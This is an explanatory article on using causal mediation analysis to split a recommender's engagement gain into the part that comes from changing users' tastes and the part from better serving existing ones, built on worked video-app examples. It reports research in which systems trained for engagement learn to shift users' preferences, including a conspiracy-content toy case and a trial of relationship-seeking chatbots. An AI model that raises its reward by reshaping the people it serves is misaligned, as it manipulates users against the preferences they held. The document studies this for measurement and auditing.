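# Separating engagement gained through preference change from engagement gained directly

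## Two ways a system can gain engagement, and what an experiment shows about them

Recommender systems choose what each person sees on a digital service, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed or the product at the top of a page. Companies judge these systems largely by engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, minutes watched or return visits. A system can raise engagement by better serving the preferences people already have, or by changing those preferences so that people want more of what it offers. Researchers can use causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from epidemiology and statistics, to define these two contributions and, under demanding conditions, estimate them. Chatbots raise the same problem, since people also return to them day after day and using them may change what people want.

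Suppose a video app gives a random half of its users a new rule for ranking videos and keeps the old rule for the rest. After eight weeks, users with the new rule watch 11 more minutes a day than the others. The new rule could be matching videos better to tastes people already had, so that someone who has always liked woodworking finds good woodworking videos more easily and stays longer. Or it could have moved people's tastes towards whatever holds attention best. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, describes one way this might happen, in which a recommender tuned for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating clips, and its users gradually lose patience with anything long. The gain may well combine both effects, and one of them could be negative. For example, the total would also be 11 minutes if better matches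 added 15 and users growing tired of the app took away 4.

The *policy* (A) is the rule the system uses to choose what to show, with A = 1 for the new ranking and A = 0 for the old. *Engagement* (Y) here means minutes watched per day. A user's *disposition* (M) consists of the tastes, beliefs and habits they bring to the next session, and "preference" means the tastes.

The 11 minutes are some evidence that users now get more of what they wanted when the test began only if they come from better matches rather than changed tastes. A change in tastes may still be welcome, as when people take music courses partly to acquire tastes they lack. The company can't tell from usage logs alone where the minutes came from. As Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a person who keeps selecting the same kind of content may be acting on an existing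 preference, on the influence of earlier exposure, or on both, and a chatbot user's next prompt may likewise be partly influenced by the chatbot's previous replies.

### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

A system trained to maximise engagement can increase it by changing its users' tastes, which makes these changes a bigger problem for measurement than if they were only accidental. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Its designers intended the first, but they specified only the goal, not how to reach it.

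Some tastes yield more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*: the catalogue may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in many. Shifting users towards these tastes does little to win the next click, but over a longer horizon an early shift can increase total engagement. Companies increasingly train recommenders for the long run by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards.

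*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can show conspiracy content to Bob, who dislikes it. The first item scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100, because each reward reflects what Bob wants at that moment. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to show him conspiracies every time. Bob would have objected to this policy before his tastes changed, but afterward he would object to any other. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a change in someone's tastes was good.

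Carroll and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift in response to what they see, and compared a short-sighted recommender with a long-run one trained by reinforcement learning. The long-run system got more engagement, 7.49 to 5.71. But when the researchers evaluated the same viewing by the users' original tastes, the short-sighted system scored 1.99 and the long-run system −0.08, so the long-run system's content was worth roughly nothing by those tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. None of this was visible in the engagement figures, which assign no value to preference change either way, so a system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well if the user stayed engaged. The simulation is weaker evidence about real platforms, because its designers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting tastes would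 increase engagement.

The incentive can also appear when the performance measure stays the same. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues changed only the training procedure, adding an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst of several learners with copies of the best. Recommenders trained this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

A chatbot trial provides evidence that a few weeks of exposure can change what real people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points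 more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet people who had used the warm versions finished with a stronger wish for AI companionship, by about 6 points, and with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. In a parallel trial, one conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. The divergence between liking and wanting in the four-week trial is what one would expect if a system gained return visits by changing its users. But the protocol fixed how often participants talked to the model, so the trial cannot show how many extra visits the stronger wish would have produced.

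### What an A/B test measures

The video app's test is a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. Researchers usually describe what it measures using *potential outcomes*. Each user has two: the minutes they would watch under the new policy and the minutes they would watch under the old one. The difference is the policy's effect on that user, which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that trying both policies on one person in turn does not solve this, because the same person at a later time counts as a different unit, with different moods and possibly different preferences. The first policy may itself have changed those preferences.

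Averages are easier to obtain, provided the two groups start out alike. If the app had let users opt in to the new ranking, enthusiasts might have chosen it, and they would have watched more anyway. This is *confounding*, in which some other factor influences both the policy a person gets and the outcome. Users of the social network X, for example, could choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological one. In a sample studied by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more frequent users of the site. Comparing the two groups directly would have mixed the effect of the feed with the effects of these differences. Assigning users by coin toss removes the problem, because nothing about a user can influence how the coin falls. The difference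 between the group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the *total effect*, the whole difference in engagement between the two policies.

The experiment must meet two conditions. First, one user's viewing time must not depend on which policy other users received, which is doubtful where friends send each other clips. Second, the company must average over everyone it assigned, including people who left. Otherwise, a policy that drives away light users will appear to raise viewing when it has only changed who remains. If both conditions hold, a large platform usually has enough users to measure the effect precisely. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that ran for five weeks with about a million users in each of eight groups.

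The total effect does not show how much engagement comes through each of two paths. These paths can be drawn in a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The *preference path* has an arrow from policy to disposition and another from disposition to engagement. Disposition is the *mediator*, a variable that the policy changes and that in turn changes engagement. The *direct path* is a single arrow from policy to engagement. It stands for every route that does not run through a changed disposition, including better matches and the system learning more about a user who has stayed the same. Randomisation ensures that nothing else in the graph influences which policy a user gets, but disposition can still be influenced by everything else in the user's life as well as by the policy.

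Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, state that, in general, randomising the treatment identifies its total effect but neither of the parts. Numbers for the video app show how little the experiment reveals about those parts. Suppose the users fall into three groups, according to whether they are fond of short clips by the end of the eight weeks.

| Users | Share | Fond of short clips under the old policy | Fond under the new policy | Minutes under the old policy | Minutes under the new policy |
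|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fond either way | 25% | yes | yes | 84 | 84 |
| Fond only under the new policy | 25% | no | yes | 40 | 84 |
| Not fond either way | 50% | no | no | 40 | 40 |

Average viewing is 51 minutes under the old policy and 62 under the new one, a gain of 11. The whole gain comes from the people in the middle row, who watch 44 minutes more under the new policy and also acquire a taste for short clips. The new taste may have caused the increase, in which case they would have kept watching 40 minutes without it. Or they may be people with free evenings for whom the old policy never found anything good and the new one did. In that case they would have watched 84 minutes whatever happened to their tastes, and the fondness for short clips is a by-product. The preference path accounts for all 11 minutes under the first explanation and none under the second, but the table is the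 same under both. Even a company that could see both potential outcomes for every user couldn't tell which explanation was true. It would need to know how long the people in the middle row would watch under the new policy with their old tastes, and no user is ever in that position.

Real experiments have the same limitation. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm therefore changed both engagement and disposition, but the trial does not measure how much of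 the extra engagement came from the change in disposition. Posts in the algorithmic feed had also drawn nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and livelier posts could hold people's attention without changing their minds.

Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it did not shift their political views back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, but acknowledge that people who had chosen different feeds may also differ in ways the study did not measure. If their explanation is right, an A/B test on a mature platform compares a new policy with an old one that has already affected everyone in the test.

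### Why "controlling for" disposition does not settle the matter

An analyst who has measured users' tastes at the end of the test will probably think of an older method, controlling for those tastes. The analyst fits one regression, a formula that predicts minutes from the policy alone, and then another that predicts minutes from the policy and tastes together. This method treats the policy's remaining effect in the second regression as direct and attributes the rest to changes in taste. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* reports that leading journals in social and personality psychology rarely publish an issue without such an analysis, although statisticians have criticised its assumptions for decades.

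When the analyst applies the remedy to the table, average viewing is 84 minutes under either policy among users fond of short clips, and 40 minutes under either policy among the rest. Controlling for taste therefore leaves no policy effect, and the regression attributes all 11 minutes to the preference path. This is correct if the new taste caused the extra viewing, but entirely wrong if the empty evenings did. In that case, spare time made people more likely both to pick up the taste and to watch, and the regression has counted the influence of spare time as an influence of taste.

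Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why random assignment does not solve this problem. In his example, some students in a course are randomly assigned weekly quizzes, and the question is whether quizzes raise grades by making students study more. If two students study the same number of hours but only one has quizzes, the one without quizzes probably loves mathematics more, since she studied that much unprompted, and she will probably do better on the exam. Among students with equal hours, quizzes therefore appear to lower grades, even if they help everyone. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but matching students on study hours, which the quizzes had changed, made the comparison unfair. In data that Simonsohn simulated, a variable that mediated none of the effect appeared to mediate all of it.

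The same doubt applies to the chatbot trial. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who felt sadder when conversations ended also had a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, but they call this an association. They randomised the chatbot's warmth, not participants' sadness, and a lonely person might well score high on both sadness and the wish for companionship. When a hidden trait such as loneliness or spare time moves disposition and engagement in the same direction, the regression overstates the preference path and understates the direct one. A trait that moves them in opposite directions reverses the error. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

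## Natural direct and indirect effects defined

The video app's test did not measure how long users would watch under the new ranking with their old tastes. Causal mediation analysis uses this watch time to define the direct and indirect effects.

The idea comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered how to separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. They showed that the usual method, adjusting for the intermediate, can give a biased answer. Even a randomised trial in which each participant spends one period exposed and another unexposed cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

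The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 2000 that the notion of an indirect effect had no operational meaning, but he soon changed his mind. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) defined both effects in general terms, gave conditions under which they can be determined from data, and described examples of decisions that depend on them. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) wrote that researchers did not study these effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland's paper.

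Applied researchers have been slow to adopt the new definitions. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, found that fewer than 4% of mediation analyses in top psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 used the causal approach. The rest mostly used regression, where the indirect effect is a product of two coefficients and has no meaning apart from the model. In the causal approach, researchers define the effect before choosing a model.

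### The definitions

Let M(0) be the disposition a user would have under the old policy, and M(1) their disposition under the new one. Let Y(a, m) be the minutes that user would watch under policy a with disposition m. Placing one potential outcome inside another gives a *nested* potential outcome. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the minutes a user would watch under the new policy with the disposition they would have had under the old one. E[ ] is the average over all users.

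| Effect | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | The policy changes and dispositions change with it |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | The policy changes, but each user keeps the disposition they would have had under the old one |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | Users have the new policy throughout, and their dispositions move from what the old policy would have made them to what the new one makes them |
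| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | The policy changes while every user has the same disposition, m |

The natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Their sum is

{E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]} + {E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]}.

When the natural direct and indirect effects are added, E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels, leaving E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. A user under policy a would have disposition M(a), so Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a), the user's viewing under that policy. The sum is therefore E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the total effect that an A/B test estimates. The same cancellation works for each user separately, and it requires no assumption about how policy and disposition combine to produce viewing.

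Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an invented high-school student, Bo, and a college preparation course. Without the course, Bo would have low self-awareness and score 4 for college readiness. With it, Bo would have high self-awareness and score 9. If Bo took the course but stayed low in self-awareness, the score would be 7. The course therefore has a natural direct effect of 3 points on Bo and a natural indirect effect, through self-awareness, of 2 points. For another student, Ben, the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is +1, so the course lowers Ben's score by 1 point overall even though the effect through self-awareness is positive.

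M(0) is the taste a user would have after eight weeks of the old ranking, not the taste they had when the test began. If a teenager would have tired of cartoons under either ranking, that change does not contribute to the indirect effect.

### The short-clips example

A second set of numbers for the video app also gives a total effect of 11 minutes. M = 1 now means a strong taste for short clips, and M = 0 means no such taste. Average minutes per day depend on both the ranking and the taste:

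| | No strong taste (M = 0) | Strong taste (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking (A = 0) | 30 | 40 |
| New ranking (A = 1) | 33 | 53 |

The new ranking would raise the share of users with the strong taste from 20% to 50%. We assume for now that the four averages hold for every user, whichever taste that user would actually have. Someone who would never acquire the strong taste would then watch 53 minutes under the new ranking if they had it, just like the people who do acquire it. This assumption may well fail for real users, for instance if they differ in spare time.

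Three averages are enough to split the total:

- With the old ranking and the tastes it produces, viewing is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 minutes.
- With the new ranking and the tastes it produces, viewing is 0.5 × 33 + 0.5 × 53 = 43 minutes.
- With the new ranking and the tastes the old one would have produced, viewing is 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 53 = 37 minutes.

The total effect is 43 − 32 = 11 minutes, the natural direct effect is 37 − 32 = 5 minutes and the natural indirect effect is 43 − 37 = 6 minutes. The indirect effect is 6 minutes because a strong taste for short clips adds 20 minutes a day under the new ranking (53 − 33), and the ranking raises the share of users with that taste by 30 percentage points (20 × 0.3 = 6).

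### Three minutes that depend on both the ranking and the taste

The calculation changed the ranking first and the tastes second. An analyst could also change the tastes first. This requires the average for the old ranking combined with the tastes the new one produces, which is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 minutes. The four averages are then:

| | Tastes as under the old ranking | Tastes as under the new ranking |
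|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 32 | 35 |
| New ranking | 37 | 43 |

The A/B test measures only the 32 and the 43, which differ by 11. Going through 37 splits that difference into a direct effect of 5 (37 − 32) and an indirect effect of 6 (43 − 37). Going through 35 splits it into an indirect effect of 3 (35 − 32) and a direct effect of 8 (43 − 35).

The two routes give different results because the taste adds 20 minutes a day under the new ranking but 10 under the old one. The new ranking causes 30% of users to acquire the taste, and the extra 10 minutes for each of them average out to 3 minutes across all users. Those 3 minutes occur only when users have both the new ranking and the new taste. This is an *interaction*, and the calculation includes it in the effect of whichever change comes second.

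Authors name these effects differently. Robins and Greenland called an effect "pure" if it leaves out the interaction and "total" if it includes it. In their terms, the app's pure direct effect is 5 minutes and its total indirect effect is 6, while its pure indirect effect is 3 and its total direct effect is 8. Nguyen and colleagues avoid these names because "total effect" already means something else. Pearl calls both pure effects "natural", so his natural indirect effect is 3 minutes here, not 6. Readers can tell which effect a paper means by "natural indirect effect" by checking which policy the formula holds fixed.

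The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed reporting the interaction separately. His three-way decomposition of the 11 minutes consists of a pure direct effect of 5, a pure indirect effect of 3 and a *mediated interaction* of 3. His four-way decomposition, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives general formulas, also divides the pure direct effect in two. The amount by which the new ranking raises the value of the taste, (53 − 33) − (40 − 30) = 10 minutes, appears in two of the four components:

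| Component | Calculation | Minutes | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at M = 0 | 33 − 30 | 3 | The new ranking alone |
| Reference interaction | 10 × 0.2 | 2 | The new ranking serving a taste that users would have had anyway |
| Mediated interaction | 10 × 0.3 | 3 | The new ranking serving a taste that it created |
| Pure indirect effect | (40 − 30) × 0.3 | 3 | The new taste alone |

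*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* describes mediated interaction as unintuitive and hard to interpret clinically. It is easier to interpret for a recommender, where it is the gain from giving people a taste that the new system satisfies better than the old one did.

The division between the top two rows depends on an arbitrary choice of reference taste. With M = 1 as the reference, the controlled direct effect becomes 13 minutes and the reference interaction becomes −8. They still add up to 5, and the other two components do not change.

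### Why 55% and 27% are both correct

The company could report that either 55% or 27% of the 11-minute gain came through preference change. Pearl (2014) distinguishes the part of an effect for which mediation is necessary from the part for which it is sufficient. If the company kept the new ranking but stopped it from changing anyone's taste, 6 of the 11 minutes would disappear, so changed tastes were necessary for 55% of the gain. If it kept the old ranking but gave users the tastes that the new one produces, viewing would rise by 3 minutes, so changed tastes were sufficient for 27%.

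The percentages can be much further apart than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease alone, so mediation is necessary for 100% of the benefit and sufficient for 0%.

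Pearl (2014) objects to defining the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect, which gives the 6 minutes. He considers this redundant because it adds nothing to the total and direct effects. He also thinks it makes the two paths hard to compare, because the direct effect starts from the old policy and the indirect effect does not. He would start both from the old policy and accept that they need not add up to the total. In the example they come to 5 + 3 = 8 minutes, which leaves the 3 minutes of interaction unassigned. Nguyen and colleagues do not see the existence of two splits as a weakness, because they argue it exposes an arbitrary assumption in the original question that the total consists of two separate effects that do not interact.

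Reporting the 3 minutes separately seems safest, because a reader can then reconstruct either percentage. A conventional regression without an interaction term does not show them, because it has a single coefficient for taste, whereas in the example the taste is worth 10 minutes under one ranking and 20 under the other. Least squares, the standard fitting method, produces a weighted average of the two. With half of the users on each ranking, the coefficient is about 16 and the regression gives an indirect effect of 4.8 minutes. With only a tenth of users on the new ranking, it would give 3.4 minutes. The users and their behaviour are identical in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of the sizes of the test groups.

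### Giving every user the same taste

The controlled direct effect compares the rankings after setting everyone's taste to the same value, regardless of the taste each user would have had. If nobody had the strong taste for short clips, the new ranking would add 33 − 30 = 3 minutes. If everybody had it, the new ranking would add 53 − 40 = 13 minutes.

Pearl (2001) illustrates the contrast with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a treatment, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the treatment, and holding aspirin at that level makes the treatment ineffective. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive.

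In a simple model such as the short-clips example, the natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each taste is under the old ranking. This gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5 minutes. Weighting by how common each taste is under the new ranking gives the total direct effect, which is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 13 = 8 minutes.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the part of the effect that fixing the intermediate would eliminate, which can differ from the natural indirect effect. Robins and Greenland interpreted a similar quantity as the fraction of the disease due to an exposure that controlling the intermediate could prevent. If nobody had the strong taste under either ranking, the app's gain would fall from 11 minutes to 3, so removing the taste would eliminate 8 minutes, or 73%. This is more than the natural indirect effect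 of 6 minutes because it also removes the taste from the 20% who would have had it under the old ranking. If everyone had the taste, the gain would rise to 13 minutes and the difference would be −2. There is no controlled indirect effect to use instead, because fixing a user's taste blocks the preference path, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct path.

### Choosing an effect to suit the question

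An auditor will usually want to know how much of a measured gain depended on changing users, and the natural indirect effect of 6 minutes measures this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this version when researchers assume a direct effect and want to know whether there is also a mediated one. An auditor who asks whether the shift in taste would have raised viewing by itself needs the 3-minute figure instead. Neither figure measures how far tastes moved. A ranking could change users' political views considerably and still have an indirect effect of zero if the new views did not affect viewing time.

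If the company plans to release the ranking unchanged to users like those in the test, the total effect is the right forecast. If its future users will differ from those in the test, the controlled direct effects are more useful. In a country where nearly everyone already has a strong taste for short clips, the company should expect a gain nearer to 13 minutes than to 11, provided that people with a given taste behave as they did in the test. If the company is considering redesigning the ranking so that it no longer changes tastes, the natural direct effect of 5 minutes is an estimate of the gain that would remain.

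Pearl (2001) makes the same argument about a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it stopped causing headaches. The natural direct effect answers this question. A trial that gave everybody the same dose of aspirin would not, because even without the headaches, people would take different amounts for other reasons.

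Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, disagree and argue that natural effects cannot be a basis for policy. Y(1, M(0)) is a *cross-world quantity*, which combines what happens to one person under two policies that the person cannot both have experienced. Their example is hormone replacement therapy, whose users see doctors more often, have more mammograms and therefore have more breast cancers detected. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give each woman who is not on hormones exactly the screening she would have had if she were. They add that when researchers specify how they would hold a mediator fixed, they end up introducing a new variable and setting it to a chosen value, which makes the result a controlled effect. Naimi and colleagues recommend estimating controlled direct effects from the start.

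The objection is strong for launch decisions because a company cannot hold each user's taste at what the old ranking would have made it. The company can limit how many short clips appear in a row, but this would probably prevent only some of the change in taste, and it would also affect viewing directly. The company would do better to test the ranking with that limit as a third arm of the experiment and measure its total effect. The objection matters less to an auditor, who is explaining a gain that has already happened and does not need an intervention that reproduces the split. The auditor's estimate will still rest on assumptions that no experiment can fully check.

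The natural direct effect has an advantage over the total direct effect as a training target because it does not reward the system for changing users' tastes. The total direct effect weights the 3-minute and 13-minute gains by the tastes that the new ranking produces, so the system could raise its score from 8 to 13 by giving every user the strong taste. The natural direct effect weights the same gains by the tastes users would have had under the old ranking, which the new ranking cannot affect. A controlled direct effect would also remove the incentive to change tastes, but it would train the system to serve a population in which everyone has the same taste. The natural direct effect still requires the designers to choose a baseline policy, which may be difficult.

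### Proportions and comparison policies

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the *proportion mediated*, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, such as the 55% above. It makes sense only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. In the earlier example where better matches add 15 minutes and users growing tired of the app take away 4, the total is 11 minutes, the proportion mediated is −36% and the direct share is 136%. If tiredness took away 14 minutes, the total would be 1 minute and the proportion −1,400%, and a small error in measuring the total would greatly change that figure. If it took away 15, the company would see no effect in its A/B test and the proportion would be undefined, even though the ranking had made users much less fond of the app. Shellenberger (2024), in teaching slides on mediation, warns against treating the proportion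 by itself as evidence for or against mediation. Reporting both effects in minutes avoids these problems.

The effects in minutes also depend on the comparison policy. Pearl (2001) defines each effect relative to a reference value of the treatment, which for the app is the old ranking. Suppose the company compares the new ranking with a chronological feed instead. Under that feed, 10% of users would have the strong taste for short clips, and average viewing would be 30 minutes for them and 25 for everyone else, or 25.5 overall. The new ranking still yields 43 minutes, so the total effect is 17.5. If users had the new ranking but the tastes they would have under the chronological feed, average viewing would be 0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 53 = 35 minutes. The natural direct effect is therefore 9.5 minutes and the natural indirect effect is 8. Changing only the comparison policy has raised the natural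 indirect effect from 6 minutes to 8 and lowered its share of the total effect from 55% to 46%.

An indirect effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a system does not change its users' tastes. If the old ranking had already given half of the users a strong taste for short clips, and the new one gave that taste to nobody else, the new ranking's entire gain would count as direct. This is a serious limitation on a mature platform. To include the old ranking's influence, an auditor needs a comparison policy without that influence, such as a chronological feed, and users who have not already spent years with the old ranking.

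## The assumptions needed to identify the two effects

The natural direct and indirect effects both depend on E[Y(1, M(0))], the average viewing if users saw the new ranking but had the tastes they would have developed under the old one. No test group provides this average, so an analyst must calculate it from the existing groups, and the calculation is correct only under certain assumptions. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if, given the assumptions, unlimited data of the kind available would determine it exactly.

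### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that an assumption called *sequential ignorability* is enough. Let X stand for what the company knew about a user before the test, such as age or past viewing, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of". The assumption combines two conditions, which must hold for all policies a and a′ and every disposition m:

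- **Policy condition:** {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X. Among users with the same X, the policy a user gets is unrelated to the dispositions they would develop and the minutes they would watch.
- **Disposition condition:** Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X. Among users with the same X and the same policy, the disposition a user develops is unrelated to how long they would watch under either policy with any given disposition.

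Under these assumptions, it is as if the company had assigned rankings by lottery and then, among the users of each ranking, assigned tastes by a second lottery. Tastes may still have a large effect on viewing, but the disposition condition rules out the possibility that people who end up with a strong taste for short clips would have watched more, or less, than other users even without that taste.

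Imai and colleagues also require *positivity*, meaning that every policy and every disposition has some chance of occurring in every group of users with the same X. In symbols, 0 < P(A = a | X) and 0 < P(M(a) = m | A = a, X). If the new ranking gave every retired user a strong taste for short clips, the company would have no data on retired people who had the new ranking but not the taste, and would have to guess their viewing from other people's. Recording more about each user makes the disposition condition more believable, but it also divides users into smaller groups, some of which may contain nobody with a particular taste.

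The last requirement is *consistency*. If a user has policy a and develops disposition m, the company observes disposition M(a) and viewing minutes Y(a, m). This means that a taste must have the same effect on viewing however it arose. If "a strong taste for short clips" meant football clips for most users of the old ranking and pranks for most users of the new one, the same label would cover two tastes that might lead to different amounts of viewing.

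### The mediation formula

Under these assumptions, the analyst can replace the missing average with quantities that the test records. The derivation takes five steps, shown here without X:

1. E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m). This groups users by the taste they would have under the old ranking and averages over the groups. It needs no causal assumption.
2. = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m). The viewing of everyone now stands in for the viewing of those who would have taste m under the old ranking. This uses the disposition condition with a = 0 and a′ = 1, and the policy condition to extend it from users of the old ranking to all users.
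3. = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1] P(M(0) = m | A = 0). The policy condition allows each test group to stand in for all users.
4. = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0). The disposition condition, this time with a = a′ = 1, allows users of the new ranking who have taste m to stand in for all its users. Positivity ensures that such people exist, and consistency turns M(0) into the taste that the company observes in the old-ranking group.
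5. = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0). Consistency turns Y(1, m) into observed minutes.

The last line is the *mediation formula*. It takes the average viewing for each taste among users of the new ranking and weights it by how common that taste is among users of the old one. In the short-clips example this gives the 37 minutes found earlier. When X matters, the analyst applies the formula within each group of similar users and then averages over the groups. The two effects become:

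- Natural direct effect = Σₘ {E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]} P(M = m | A = 0)
- Natural indirect effect = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] {P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)}

Steps 2 and 4 both use the disposition condition. Step 4 applies it to tastes and viewing under the same ranking, while step 2 applies it to a person's taste under the old ranking and the same person's viewing under the new one. Most of the philosophical dispute about natural effects is about step 2.

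### What randomising the policy leaves open

Random assignment guarantees the policy condition but doesn't help satisfy the disposition condition, because the company randomizes users' rankings and not their tastes. Pearl adds that statistics alone cannot detect a correlation between the omitted causes of the mediator and those of the outcome, so the analyst needs outside knowledge about what those causes might be.

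Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers asked whether the reports changed students' tolerance for the Klan by changing how much the students cared about order. They randomised which report each student saw, but not the student's concern for order. Conservative students may have cared more about order and in some cases also sympathised more with the Klan, whichever report they saw. This would hide part of any reduction in tolerance caused by concern for order.

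On a video app, many things besides spare time could influence both a user's taste for short clips and their viewing time. Someone in a low mood may want undemanding clips and also stay longer. A new baby, a lost job or an exam period can change both within the eight weeks of a test. Using other apps may have opposite effects on taste and viewing time, since a person who watches short clips elsewhere may acquire the taste there but have less time left for this app. Trends matter if they reach some users more than others, as when a craze for dance clips increases both the taste for short clips and viewing time among teenagers.

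The company can record some of these. Pearl points out that such variables can arise after the test begins, as long as the treatment does not affect them, so an analyst could adjust for a job loss in the third week. Ordinary adjustment does not work for a low mood that the new ranking caused.

Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, faced these difficulties at Etsy, an online marketplace. A new recommendation module got 28% more clicks than the old one, but its users clicked on search results 1.4% less often, and the proportion who bought something hardly changed. Using search clicks as the mediator, Yin and Hong estimated that the module raised the proportion of buyers by 0.50% directly and lowered it by 0.28% by reducing search clicks. Etsy launched the module and decided to improve its search.

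Yin and Hong acknowledge that nobody can verify the disposition condition. They deal with unmeasured behaviour on Etsy's hundreds of other pages and modules by assuming linear relationships throughout, but this does not help with differences that existed between users before the test. Etsy lets people buy without an account, so it often doesn't even know their age. Someone who arrives intending to buy will probably search more and buy more. If so, searching looks more valuable than it is, and both estimates are too large.

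### How spare time can look like preference change

An invented example shows how wrong the formula can be. Half of the app's users have a lot of spare time (U = 1) and half have little (U = 0). Minutes per day are 30 + 20U + 5A, so having a lot of spare time adds 20 minutes, the new ranking adds 5, and a taste for short clips has no effect. But people with more spare time are more likely to develop that taste.

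| | Little spare time | Much spare time | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste under the old ranking | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Strong taste under the new ranking | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Minutes under the old ranking | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Minutes under the new ranking | 35 | 55 | 45 |

The total effect is 5 minutes, all of it direct. But suppose the company has not recorded spare time. Among users of the new ranking, 70% of those with the strong taste have much spare time, so they average 35 + 0.7 × 20 = 49 minutes. Of those without the taste, 30% have much spare time, so they average 35 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 minutes. The taste therefore appears to add 8 minutes.

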